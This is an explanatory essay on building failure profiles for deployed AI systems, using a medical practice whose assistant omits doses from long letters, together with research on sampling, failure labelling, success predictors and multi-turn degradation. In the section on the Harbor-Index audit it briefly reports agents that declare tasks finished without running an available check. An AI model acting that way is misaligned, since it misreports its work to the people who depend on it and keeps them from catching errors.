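# Designing Tasks Around the Known Failures of AI Systems in Deployment

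## Failure profiles, and what it means to design tasks around them

AI systems in daily use fail unevenly. A system may handle nearly all the work an organisation gives it and still fail repeatedly on one kind of input or at one step. If the pattern is stable, the people who run the system can describe it in advance. They can then rearrange the task so that these failures do less damage, instead of tolerating the errors or replacing the system. Office staff and programmers routinely do this informally, but doing it reliably requires measurement, and not every failure can be designed around.

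In a hypothetical doctor's practice, a clerk uses an AI assistant to copy every medicine and its dose from hospital specialists' letters into patients' records. The assistant copies the doses correctly from letters of about a page, but it leaves some out when letters run to five or six pages. The clerk doesn't notice the omissions because the doses it does copy are right and the list looks complete.

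The core of the assistant is a model, in this case a large language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply. The *harness* is the software around the model that supplies its inputs, tools and memory and handles its outputs. The practice's harness is a small program that turns each letter into plain text, attaches an instruction and writes the model's answer into a form. The *context* is everything the model has available when it produces an answer, including instructions, documents and earlier turns of a conversation. The *deployment* is the whole arrangement in which the practice uses the system: the model, the harness, the clerk, the doctors who rely on the record, and the rule about which letters the assistant may process.

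A *failure profile* is a tested description of the conditions under which a particular AI system fails, how often, in what way, how badly, and how visibly. A usable profile might record that the assistant omits at least one dose in a fifth of letters over three pages, that it almost never invents a dose, that a missing blood thinner could put a patient in hospital, and that nothing in the output reveals the omission. Getting these figures requires testing the assistant on real letters with known answers. Visibility belongs in the profile because it determines who can catch the error. Google PAIR's *Errors + Graceful Failure*, a chapter of a design guidebook, uses the term "background errors" for errors that neither the user nor the system detects, such as the omitted dose. User complaints are unlikely to reveal these errors, so the guidebook recommends a dedicated quality process to look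 for them.

### Accommodating the failure, or changing the deployment

An *accommodation* is a change to how people present, divide or check a task, made to work around a known failure without changing the rest of the deployment.

Specialists' letters contain a lot of history, examination findings and courtesies, so the harness could change the input by passing on only the paragraphs that mention medicines. The model then works on something close to a short letter, which it handles well. The risk moves to the filter, which might discard a paragraph containing a dose before the model receives it.

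It could split the work by having the harness send one page at a time, ask for the doses on that page, and join the lists. This keeps each request short, but joining the lists is a *handoff*, a passing of partial results from one step to the next, and handoffs have their own failures. A drug named at the foot of page two with its dose at the top of page three may appear on neither list, and a dose that the specialist changed halfway through the letter may appear twice with different numbers.

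Or it could add a check. A few lines of ordinary code count the expressions in the letter that look like doses ("5 mg", "two tablets daily") and compare the count with the number of entries in the answer. If the two numbers differ, a pharmacist reads the letter. The check doesn't change the assistant's error rate, but it catches some of the errors before they reach the record. It also takes the pharmacist's time and raises some false alarms.

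None of these changes the model or the range of letters that the practice accepts. The alternatives do: the practice could buy another model, pay to retrain this one on long letters, limit the assistant to letters under two pages, or withdraw it. The boundary is a little blurry, because sending *every* long letter to the pharmacist amounts to narrowing the permitted use. Sending her only the letters with a mismatched count is a check, because the assistant still does the work on long letters. Accommodations are usually cheaper and quicker, and easy to undo, but sometimes the errors that remain are too many or too serious, and then the deployment has to change.

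### Why average accuracy is a poor guide

Suppose the practice receives 1,000 letters a month, 900 short and 100 long, and the assistant makes a mistake on 1% of the short ones and 20% of the long ones. That produces 9 + 20 = 29 faulty records, for an average accuracy of 97.1%. This average doesn't show that the long letters, a tenth of the total, produce more than two thirds of the errors, which somebody redesigning the task needs to know. It also doesn't predict accuracy at a practice with a different mix of letters. If half of another practice's letters are long, the same assistant with the same error rates will produce 105 faulty records in 1,000, and its accuracy will be 89.5%.

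An average also says nothing about harm. Twenty missing doses of a skin cream and twenty missing doses of insulin give the same percentage.

### The jagged frontier

This unevenness is usually called the "jagged frontier", a name that comes from an experiment with management consultants. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, first circulated as a working paper in September 2023, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) gave 758 Boston Consulting Group staff realistic assignments under three conditions. One group had no AI. The second had GPT-4, then the most capable model available, and the third had GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to write instructions for it.

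About half the consultants worked through 18 small tasks connected with launching a new shoe. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the tasks and worked about 25% faster, and graders rated their answers much higher. The other half had to advise a chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet that seemed to favor one brand and interview notes that, read carefully, showed it was the wrong choice. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with both GPT-4 and the training materials. The difference between the two AI groups is too uncertain (p of about 0.08) to conclude that the training did harm, but it did not help. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) explains that GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed the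 clue in the interviews, and the consultants tended to adopt its wrong answer.

Graders who did not know the right answer also scored each recommendation for clarity and coherence. Recommendations written with AI scored higher, even when the consultant had chosen the wrong brand. This is the most troubling finding for anyone who hopes a careful reader will catch the errors, because the wrong recommendations lacked the usual signs of careless work.

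The experiment does not measure how common such failures are. Dell'Acqua and colleagues used a single task of the second kind and adjusted it through several pretests until GPT-4 could not do it unaided, a limitation they acknowledge. GPT-4 is also now a very old model. But the experiment does establish that a model can be able to do only one of two tasks that professionals find comparably difficult, and that the professionals may not be able to tell which one. The "jagged frontier" is the boundary between what a model can and cannot do, and it moves with each new model.

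The unevenness has not gone away. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) cites a safety report's finding that leading systems excel in difficult domains but still fail at some forms of counting and spatial reasoning. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose to chart the unevenness by scoring a model on each skill in standard deviations above or below the human average. In their worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above expert humans on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below the human average on a set of visual puzzles. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.47 above the human average on the puzzles. A chart like that helps someone choosing between models, but it is much too coarse for the doctor's practice, which needs to know about page counts. A failure profile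 describes the system on the task it actually does. Morris and colleagues also separate the model from the system around it, with its tools and interface, and point out that users may meet a different pattern of strengths and weaknesses from the one in the benchmarks.

### Gans's model: local errors that users cannot see

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) gives an economist's account of why this unevenness makes a tool hard to use well. It describes the errors as local, because a small change in the task can turn a right answer into a wrong one, and opaque, because users do not know in advance where the errors will occur.

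The model starts with all possible tasks laid out along a line, similar tasks close together. At scattered points on the line the AI has the right answer. Gans places these points at random with an average density λ (a Poisson process), and he lets the correct answer wander between them as a Brownian motion, a random path on which uncertainty builds up with distance. For a task between two known points, the AI interpolates. If the gap between the points has length X and the task lies at distance d from one end, the expected squared error is

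σ² = d(X − d) / X.

This is zero at the ends of the gap and peaks at X/4 in the middle. Its average over the gap is X/6.

The gaps have an average length of 1/λ. But a task picked at random is more likely to land in a long gap than in a short one, because long gaps take up more of the line, so the gap around it has an average length of 2/λ. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. It doubles the expected error, from 1/(6λ) to 1/(3λ). Gans illustrates it with a bridge whose spans alternate between two metres and eight. The average span is five metres, but a person walking across spends 80% of the way on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres. The same effect appears if the practice counts doses instead of letters. With two medicines in each short letter and twelve in each long one, the long letters make up a tenth of the post but contain two fifths of the doses.

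In this model, scaling up means adding known points. If the builders double the number of pylons, the short spans shrink to one metre and the long ones to four. The walker is safer everywhere but still spends 80% of the way on the longer spans. So average scores can improve a lot while surprises keep coming from the same sort of place.

The user's ability to see σ² then matters as much as how good the AI is. Gans writes the net benefit of using it on a given task as 1 − σ²/q, where q is the amount of error the user can tolerate, which is large when mistakes do little harm and small when they do a lot. A user who cannot see σ² has to use the tool for every task or not at all, and should use it only if q is at least 1/(3λ). A user who can see σ² for each task relies on the AI where σ² is below q and does the rest some other way. That user gains something from the tool at any level of stakes,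 even when q is too small to justify adopting it blindly. Real users get only noisy hints about σ², and the noisier the hints, the closer these users are to the blind case.

The length of a letter is one such hint, and a failure profile is a collection of them. In a footnote, Gans also allows for accommodations, noting that mastering a tool includes learning to move a task into a more reliable region by rewriting it, breaking it up, adding context or changing tools. He also derives a limit on how fast anybody can learn the map by trial. Learning can be quick when the work is narrow and follows stable templates, but it is slow for open-ended work. This suggests that copying doses is a far better candidate for this approach than strategy consulting.

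Gans's model is theoretical, and he does not fit it to data. The error doubles relative to a benchmark that gives every gap equal weight. An organisation that tests on a random sample of its own letters would avoid this doubling, though it would still get only an average. More important, the gaps in his baseline model are random, whereas the practice has trouble with a whole recognisable class of letters. That difference favours accommodation, because errors without a pattern would give the clerk nothing to act on.

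It is also not settled that stronger models stay as uneven as the bridge suggests. Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, asked 30 model variants for as many distinct ideas as they could produce on each of 155 scientific questions. The weaker models produced few ideas on every question, while the stronger models' counts ranged from very low to very high. This result fits Gans's picture but is weak evidence for it, because the count has a minimum and no maximum, so some widening was bound to come with a higher average. A short list of ideas is also not an error in the way that a missing dose is.

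### Older relatives of the practice

Human factors research, the study of how people work with equipment, has long asked which parts of a job to give to a machine. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that listed what people do better, such as improvising and exercising judgement, and what machines do better, such as fast and repetitive calculation. Engineers used such lists for decades to divide work between people and machines. Nehemiah Jordan objected in 1963 that people and machines complement each other and should not be compared item by item. Sidney Dekker and David Woods argued in 2002 that handing over part of a job changes the rest of it, because the person takes on new duties such as watching the machine. Both objections apply here. A clerk who spends the day on flagged letters has a different job than before, and may do it worse. A fixed list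 also goes out of date, so a failure profile has to name the particular system it describes. A closer parallel is the "operational design domain" in automated driving, the engineering standard's term for the conditions, such as road, weather and time of day, in which a driving system is designed to work. It is mainly used to limit where the system may operate, much like a narrower permitted use, whereas an accommodation tries to change the task so that it falls within the system's limits.

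### Two questions for the practitioner

Anyone considering an accommodation has to ask whether the failure follows from something visible before anybody uses the output, and whether the task can be changed at that point.

For the dropped doses, both answers are yes at more than one point. The page count is known when the letter arrives, so the harness can trim or split the letter then. The mismatch between the doses in the letter and those in the list appears after the model answers but before anything enters the patient's record.

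*The Shape of AI*, published on One Useful Thing by Ethan Mollick, who co-authored the consultants' experiment, describes a real case of the same type. In two days, researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews, which are painstaking surveys of medical studies. The system could not open supplementary files or write to authors for unpublished data. These gaps accounted for less than 1% of the errors but were enough to rule out full automation. A person who knows how such studies work can tell when a needed figure is in a supplementary file and retrieve it.

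A failure can be detectable even when changing the task can't fix it. Software can detect that a fax is too faint to read reliably, but if the hospital has no better copy, rewording the request or splitting the task won't recover the numbers. The letter has to go to a person who can telephone the specialist. The consultants with the brand case were worse off, since they had no sign beforehand that GPT-4 would miss the clue, and its wrong answers read well. If the practice couldn't detect its assistant's failures either, it wouldn't know when to use an accommodation. It would have to change the deployment or check every list against the full letter, which is most of the work the assistant was supposed to save.

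## Measuring where and how the system fails

Suppose a doctor at the practice finds a blood thinner missing from a patient's record and traces the gap to a six-page letter. She can't tell from one case whether the letter's length caused the gap, or how many other records have gaps. To find out, the practice has to read what the provider states about the system, sample real letters, score the assistant's answers and label the failures. It then runs the same letters again to see which failures recur, and changes one condition at a time to test the suspected cause.

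### What the provider's documents supply and omit

Developers of large models commonly publish a *system card* with a major release, a report on the tests they ran and the weaknesses they found. Its limitations section is a quick way to find likely failures to test for. If it lists trouble with scanned tables, the practice should collect plenty of letters that contain them. But the card reports how the model performed on the developer's own tests, usually in the developer's own harness. It won't include the omission rate on five-page letters from the local hospital, because the developer has never seen those letters.

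Published scores can also miss much of what happens between a system and its users. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) rates benchmarks, the standard test sets behind many such scores, from 0 to 2 on eight dimensions. A benchmark gets a 2 for grounding, one of these dimensions, only if it explicitly measures behaviour such as clarifying what the user meant or repairing a misunderstanding. Testing whether the system retains facts the user stated earlier is not enough. If page four of a letter is missing, the assistant should ask for it, but a high score for answering questions about complete documents is no evidence that it will.

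European law will require something closer to a failure profile, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 of the EU AI Act lists what a provider's instructions for use must contain. In the version on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, they must give the expected level of accuracy, the metrics behind it, and "any known and foreseeable circumstances that may have an impact" on it. Where appropriate, they must also cover performance for particular groups of people and specifications for the input data. A provider who knows that long letters cause omissions would therefore have to tell the practice. But the article doesn't require a separate error rate for each circumstance, or a statement of whether a user could spot the error in the output.

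*Article 26*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the organisation that uses the system to take measures to follow the instructions for use. If the organisation controls the input data, it must also ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Blue Note Logic's *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* quotes this duty in full. Many accommodations alter the input, so the duty bears directly on them. A practice that trims letters before the model receives them should check that the trimmed text still fits the provider's specification.

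Neither article applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, extended the deadlines when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Both articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to products that already fall under the EU safety laws in Annex I. The assistant's status probably depends on whether the law treats it as a medical device. In the meantime, the practice can ask its supplier for the same information in the contract.

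### Sampling real tasks

The sample should come from the ordinary post over several months, not from complaints.

Small samples are weaker evidence than they look, especially when they contain no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n letters all come out right is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1% and n at 300, that chance is just under 5%. After 300 letters without a failure, the practice can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes, this upper limit is roughly 3/n. At 1,000 letters a month, a 1% failure rate would still put about ten faulty records into the files each month.

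The same arithmetic applies separately to each type of letter. A random sample of 300 contains about 30 long ones, and even if the system handles all 30 correctly, its failure rate on long letters could still be as high as 10%. To lower that limit to 1% by random sampling, the practice would have to score 3,000 letters. It could instead sort the post by page count and draw long letters directly, which is called stratified sampling, and would then need to score only 300.

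Sampling each type of letter separately saves more reading when the type is rarer. If 1% of letters carry handwritten corrections and the assistant gets a fifth of those wrong, such failures occur in 0.2% of all letters, and the practice would need about 1,500 random letters for a 95% chance of seeing one. If somebody can pick out the letters with corrections, 14 of them give the same chance. A stratified sample doesn't have the same mix of letters as the post, so the overall failure rate has to weight each type by its real share, here nine tenths for short letters and one tenth for long ones.

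Even when failures turn up, the estimated failure rate is still imprecise. Twenty failures in 100 long letters are compatible with a true rate from about 13% to 29%, and halving that range takes roughly four times as many letters.

All of this assumes that the letters are independent. Letters from one clinic share a template and often an author, so ten of them carry less information than ten from different clinics. A standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of letters per clinic and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a clinic. With ten letters from each of 30 clinics and a ρ of 0.2, the 300 letters carry about as much information as 107 independent ones, and finding no failures rules out only failure rates above 2.8%.

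### Scoring the answers, and checking the answer key

For each sampled letter, a pharmacist should write out the correct list of medicines and doses before she looks at the assistant's list, since starting from that list could lead her to repeat its omissions. The practice also has to decide in advance what counts as a failure. For example, "5 mg twice daily" and "10 mg a day" describe the same daily amount, but the patient may need it split into two doses.

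Answer keys also contain errors. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks and then examined the tasks that leading models mostly failed. Human reviewers rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidate tasks as broken. In one, the scoring program accepted 0.304 but rejected "30.4 percentage points". Another benchmark included questions about a speaker's emotion, but the software had discarded the audio and supplied only a transcript. Several tasks had the wrong official answer. For these, all 16 combinations of model and harness had agreed on another answer, which a manual check found correct.

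Shi and colleagues recommend checking the key whenever every leading model disagrees with it in the same way. The practice could do this by running a second model over its test letters. If both models disagreed with the key in the same way, that would be a reason to look at the letter again, but not proof that the key is wrong, because models can share a mistake.

### Labelling the failures

A useful label describes both the input and the error. For the letters, it might record the page count, the number of medicines, the scan quality and the hospital, and whether a dose was omitted, wrong or attached to the wrong drug. The practice needs the input features of the successes too. If 60% of the failures come from one hospital, the practice can't tell whether that hospital's letters fail more often until it knows what share of the successes came from there.

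Labelling gets harder with *agents*, systems in which a model works through many steps and uses tools such as searches and databases, because the visible symptom may appear many steps after its cause. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 150 customer-service tasks at a simulated computer-parts shop. One customer asked about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", a brand that the shop's database stored as "VortexLabs". Three models searched for the name with the space, found nothing and reported that the shop did not carry the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered by searching for the product names instead. A useful label for the failure would be "empty search result, no second spelling tried", which points to a repair in the harness. "Wrong answer about stock" would also be accurate, but it would not help anyone find the repair.

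The same symptom can also call for different repairs. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) contrasts an agent that ignores the error message and keeps retrying a failed tool call with one that sends a valid request to an outside service that has changed or gone down. Both runs end in a failed call, but the first needs a limit on retries and better recovery, while the second needs someone to monitor the outside service. The paper therefore gives each failure four labels: whether the agent, its surroundings or both were responsible, what went wrong, the stage of the work where it happened, and the capability involved.

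Li and colleagues applied the scheme to 397 failures from research papers and 1,196 from GitHub, where programmers share code and report bugs. The papers focused on planning and reasoning, while the GitHub reports were mostly about tools, execution and infrastructure. They caution that the difference may reflect which failures each source makes visible, which is another reason for the practice to draw its own random sample.

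Labels are only useful if two people would apply them in the same way. The usual measure of this is Cohen's κ, which removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose two people each mark 10 of the same 100 failures as "wrong drug". By chance they would agree on 82%, mostly because both left the label off. A κ of 0.66 would mean that about seven of their ten cases matched, and a κ of 0.51 would mean that between five and six did. In a pilot, Li and colleagues reached a κ of only 0.3 to 0.4. After they clarified the boundaries between categories, two people working independently reached 0.61 to 0.79, depending on the label and the source.

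The Harbor-Index project, the work of Shi and colleagues, is a test of labelling at a much larger scale. They had a Claude model describe the cause of each failure in a sample of failed runs, grouped the descriptions and turned the groups into labels with written definitions. People then labelled 200 failed runs independently, with a κ of 0.66. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which served as an automatic judge, reached 0.51 against the combined human labels. Shi and colleagues used it to label 6,028 trajectories, the complete records of failed runs on hard tasks. (Their methods appendix gives slightly smaller counts, 182 and 5,898.)

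Even 0.51 probably overstates the judge's performance, because the team revised the definitions over 14 rounds against the same human-labelled runs they used to calculate the final figure. The average also hides large differences between labels. The judge reached 0.5 on only six of the twelve, and Shi and colleagues report the other six together as "others". One of these, "unverified claim", covers agents that declare a task finished without running an available check. The judge applied this label about a tenth as often as it should have, so anyone who planned accommodations from the judge's counts would badly underestimate the problem.

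Large differences in the counts are still informative. Across the six combinations of leading model and harness, the judge found wrong factual answers in 23% to 27% of the failed runs and syntax errors in about 1%. No plausible amount of mislabelling would reverse that order, but mislabelling could account for a gap of two percentage points between two models. An organisation that uses such a judge should have people label a random sample of about a hundred of its own failures and compare their labels with the judge's, category by category. It should also read the cases in a category before building anything around it.

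The audit also shows that a profile has to specify the harness. GPT-5.4 gave wrong factual answers in about 27% of its failed runs under both OpenAI's Codex harness and a general one called Terminus-2. But missing tools, blocked networks and similar obstacles affected 3.5% of the failures under Codex and 9.3% under Terminus-2. Such obstacles were one of the labels the judge applied fairly reliably, and each figure is based on nearly 1,000 runs. Overall scores depended much more on the model than on the harness, but harness faults may be easier to fix than model faults.

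### Chance, pattern and cause

A model's output usually varies between runs on the same input, because the software picks each word partly at random. If 20 of 100 long letters fail, the same 20 might fail every time, or every long letter might have a 20% chance of failing on each run.

Running all 100 letters five more times would show whether the failures are random or systematic. A letter with a 20% chance of failure has only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of failing all five reruns. The reruns should include the letters that passed, since if every letter carries the same risk, about 16 of those 80 will fail next time. The result affects the choice of accommodation, because a second attempt may fix a random failure but will usually repeat a systematic one. The reruns also have to use the deployed system, because the tasks prone to failure tend to stay the same within one model but differ between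 models.

A stable pattern does not by itself show why the system fails. Long letters contain more medicines, so the system has more chances to omit one. Short letters have two medicines and fail 1% of the time, or about 0.5% per medicine. At that rate, a letter with twelve medicines would fail about 6% of the time if omissions were independent. The long letters fail 20% of the time, so the number of medicines alone would account for less than a third of their failures.

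To test the effect of length, the practice can take 100 short letters, add four pages of harmless history and courtesies to a copy of each, and run both versions. The medicines stay the same, so only the length differs. Only letters where one version passes and the other fails help show whether length matters. If 12 letters fail only when padded and 2 fail only in their original form, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 1.3% of the time if length had no effect. The practice can also run long letters against copies cut down to the paragraphs about medicines, which gives an early indication of whether trimming would work. The test for the graphics cards is easier because it only requires repeating the request with the space removed.

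The confirming test needs new letters because someone who compares failures and successes on twenty features will, on average, find one that appears significant at the usual 5% threshold even if none of them matters.

### Predicting failures from outside the system

The practice can then use its profile to predict which new letters the system will get wrong. A length of more than three pages is already a crude predictor, and a better one would combine several features into a probability of success. These predictors are programs that learn from the system's past results, and they are separate from any predictions the system makes about its own failures.

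The quality of such a predictor depends on its calibration and discrimination. A predictor is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 80% of the tasks given an 80% chance of success do succeed. *Discrimination* is how well it separates successes from failures. This is usually measured by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

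Suppose an assistant copies six of ten letters correctly. A predictor gives five of the letters an 80% chance of success, and four succeed. It gives the other five a 40% chance, and two succeed. The probabilities match the success rates, so calibration is perfect. The AUROC compares each of the six successes with each of the four failures, which makes 24 pairs. The success has the higher probability in 12 pairs and the lower in 2. The other 10 are ties, which count half, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71.

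A second predictor that gave every letter 60% would also be perfectly calibrated on these ten, but its AUROC would be 0.5, so it couldn't help anyone decide which letters to check. A third might give 99% to every success and 95% to every failure. Its AUROC would be 1, but anyone who trusted the 95% scores would be wrong about all four failures. Ranking letters for the pharmacist to check requires discrimination, and estimating how many errors will get through requires calibration.

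A predictor for one kind of letter is easy to build from that practice's records. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to build predictors that work across very different tasks. They wrote 18 scales, each grading how much an item demands of one thing, from 0 to 5 and above. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and the other two cover atypicality (how unlikely it is that similar text has appeared elsewhere) and volume (which grows with the time a competent person would need). They used a language model to apply the scales to 16,108 test items from 20 benchmarks, producing a test battery called ADeLe, for annotated demand levels.

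A model tested on the whole battery gets an ability score on each scale, which is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. To keep other difficulties from affecting the estimate, the team used only items whose other demands were no higher than the level being tested. In their simplified example with four scales, a model with abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2) should fail an item with demands of (0, 4, 1, 0), because the second demand exceeds the second ability. Comparing demands with abilities in this way suggests which demand to reduce.

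Zhou and colleagues trained a separate random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, for each of 15 models. Each forest took the 18 demand levels and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess, and estimated the probability that its model would succeed. The AUROC was 0.88 for GPT-4o and averaged 0.84 over all the models, weighted towards the more accurate ones. A language model fine-tuned to predict success from the question text did equally well on AUROC, but its probabilities were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 1 for the random forest. It also took 300 hours of GPU time to train for each model, while the random forest took four seconds.

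Performance fell on unfamiliar material. When the team withheld whole tasks from training, the average AUROC was 0.81. When they withheld whole benchmarks, it was 0.75, and the calibration error rose to 4 points. AUROC fell most, by between 0.05 and 0.11, for reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. This drop matters most because reasoning models are now the norm. Zhou and colleagues hypothesize that the battery is the cause, since it has few very hard items and leaves many combinations of demands uncovered.

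With an AUROC of 0.75, about one success–failure pair in four is ranked in the wrong order. A predictor this accurate is useful for deciding where to sample more heavily, but it doesn't justify skipping a check on insulin doses. The battery also has few tasks in which a system acts over many steps, and the models are old. An organisation with one narrow task will probably do better with its own page counts and scan measurements. ADeLe is more useful to an organisation that keeps meeting new kinds of work and has no past results to learn from.

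The study appeared in *Nature* in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*. Other researchers have also used the scales. *Scales++* (2025) uses them to choose small subsets of test items that are cheaper to run, and *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) anchors them to estimates of how the world's population would perform on each item.

A follow-up that matters more for failure profiles adds *propensities*, tendencies such as risk aversion or answering without knowing the answer. More ability shouldn't hurt, whereas a tendency can be too strong or too weak for a task. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, therefore model the chance of success as a hill:

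P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and l and u are the lower and upper limits of what suits the task. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, a sets its steepness, and A scales the peak to 1. Propensities the team estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks not used in the estimate. Ability and propensity together predicted success better than either alone. At the practice, two assistants may read letters equally well but differ in propensity, with one leaving out a doubtful dose and the other filling in a likely one, so the profile should count omissions and inventions separately.

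### A sample profile

The profile below uses invented results for the practice's assistant. A real profile would begin with the model version, the harness, the exact instruction and the dates of the test, because the figures hold only for that combination. The ranges are 95% intervals, and where no failure occurred the table gives the upper limit. The reruns column gives the number of failed letters that failed again on at least four of five further runs. The last row is included to show that twelve letters without a failure are far too few to call the assistant safe on that condition.

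| Condition | Error | Failures / letters tested | Failure rate (range) | Failed again on reruns | Worst plausible harm | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to three pages | Omitted dose | 4 / 400 | 1% (0.4–2.5%) | 1 of 4 | Missed blood thinner, hospital admission | Nothing in the output |
| Over three pages | Omitted dose | 20 / 100 | 20% (13–29%) | 16 of 20 | Missed blood thinner, hospital admission | Nothing in the output; page count known on arrival |
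| Faint fax | Wrong digit in a dose | 6 / 15 | 40% (20–64%) | 5 of 6 | Tenfold overdose | Dose looks normal; software can measure faintness on arrival |
| Any length | Invented dose | 0 / 500 | Below 0.6% | None to rerun | Patient takes a drug nobody prescribed | Only by comparison with the letter |
| Dose changed partway through the letter | Old dose copied | 0 / 12 | Below 22% | None to rerun | Patient stays on a dose the specialist stopped | Only by comparison with the letter |

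## Changing what the system is given

Several failures in the sample profile depend on what reaches the model, such as a long letter or a faint fax. Presenting the same facts differently may prevent these failures, but only if the model can do the task in some other form. To find out, the practice can prepare short, clean and complete versions of a few failing inputs by hand and run those. If they succeed, the practice can try automating this preparation in the harness. But the harness will also change inputs that the system already handles well, and some of those will start to fail.

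### Information that arrives in pieces

People often spread a request over several messages. A clerk might ask for a patient's medicines, then say she wants only the current ones, then ask for daily totals. Language models do much worse on requests made this way than on the same requests made in a single message.

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured the loss by splitting 600 complete instructions into "shards" that each held one piece of information. The instructions covered six kinds of work, including code, database queries and arithmetic. A second model played the user and revealed at most one shard per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores averaged 39% lower than with the complete instruction. When the models received all the shards at once as a bulleted list, they kept about 95% of their original score,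 so the rewording explains little of the loss. In a smaller test on two models, splitting an instruction into just two parts was enough to cause a loss.

The models' best runs got only somewhat worse, but the gap between good and bad runs on the same instruction more than doubled. Laban and Hayashi attribute this mainly to models answering too early. The model guesses the missing details, writes a full solution, and then builds on that solution when the real details arrive. Translating a document a few sentences at a time caused no comparable loss, probably because new sentences don't change the translation of earlier ones.

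Those models are old now, but newer ones have the same problem. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, adapted 414 of the tasks and ran them on eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Average accuracy was 91.7% when the whole task came in one message and 55.4% when it came in pieces. The loss varied a lot by type of work. Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy fell from 97% to 88% on code but from 94% to 42% on database queries.

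Both experiments used simulated users. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' questions and follow-ups, and GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 to 59.0 out of 100 after the first turn. The follow-up questions may have been harder, which could explain some or all of the drop. Retrieving documents for the model doesn't remove the problem either. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), every retrieval method lost accuracy on average when the question arrived in pieces, and the method that was best on complete questions lost the most.

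### How much the model's own replies contribute

If early wrong answers mislead the model later, removing them should help. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, using GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B. (They are a different team from the one that classified agents' failures in the previous section.) They ran conversations in which the user gave the information in pieces. Then they replayed the same user messages, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", and had the model write a new final answer.

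Wiping the replies raised the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.550 to 0.577 over 2,973 conversations. This gain of 0.027 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.041) recovered, on average, only about a seventh of what the models had lost by getting the information in pieces. That loss ranged from 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.224 for Qwen3-14B.

The average combines large gains and large losses. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required calls to software tools and fell by 0.133 on code, where the earlier replies probably contained drafts worth keeping. DeepSeek V3.2's overall score fell by 0.149, while the other four models' scores rose. Among tasks with a simple right or wrong answer, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

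Wiping the replies also shortens the context, which might have explained the gain. To test this, Li and colleagues repeated the word "Acknowledged" until each replacement was as long as the original reply. In the 264 conversations where they tried both versions, the gain was 0.069 with the short replacement and 0.068 with the long one. The gain therefore came from removing the content of the old replies, and apparently not from shortening the context. But repeated filler is very regular text, so the test doesn't show that length is harmless in general.

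They then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations, chosen because the model had done worse than it did with the complete instruction. In 151 of them (63.7%), at least one replacement raised the score. It is easy to read too much into this figure, because each conversation had about six chances to improve and results varied between runs even at the least random setting. When the team repeated 60 of the strongest edits twice more, only 43 had the same kind of effect all three times. More than half of the single replacements changed nothing, and about a tenth did harm. Nobody could tell which reply to replace without trying it and scoring the result.

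The replay also keeps the user's messages fixed. A real user who received only "Acknowledged" would probably have written something different next.

### Restating the task or editing the history

These results favour restating the task whenever someone can write down everything that now applies. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, models scored 36 points higher when given the task in one complete message than when given it in pieces. Deleting the old replies brings a much smaller and less predictable gain.

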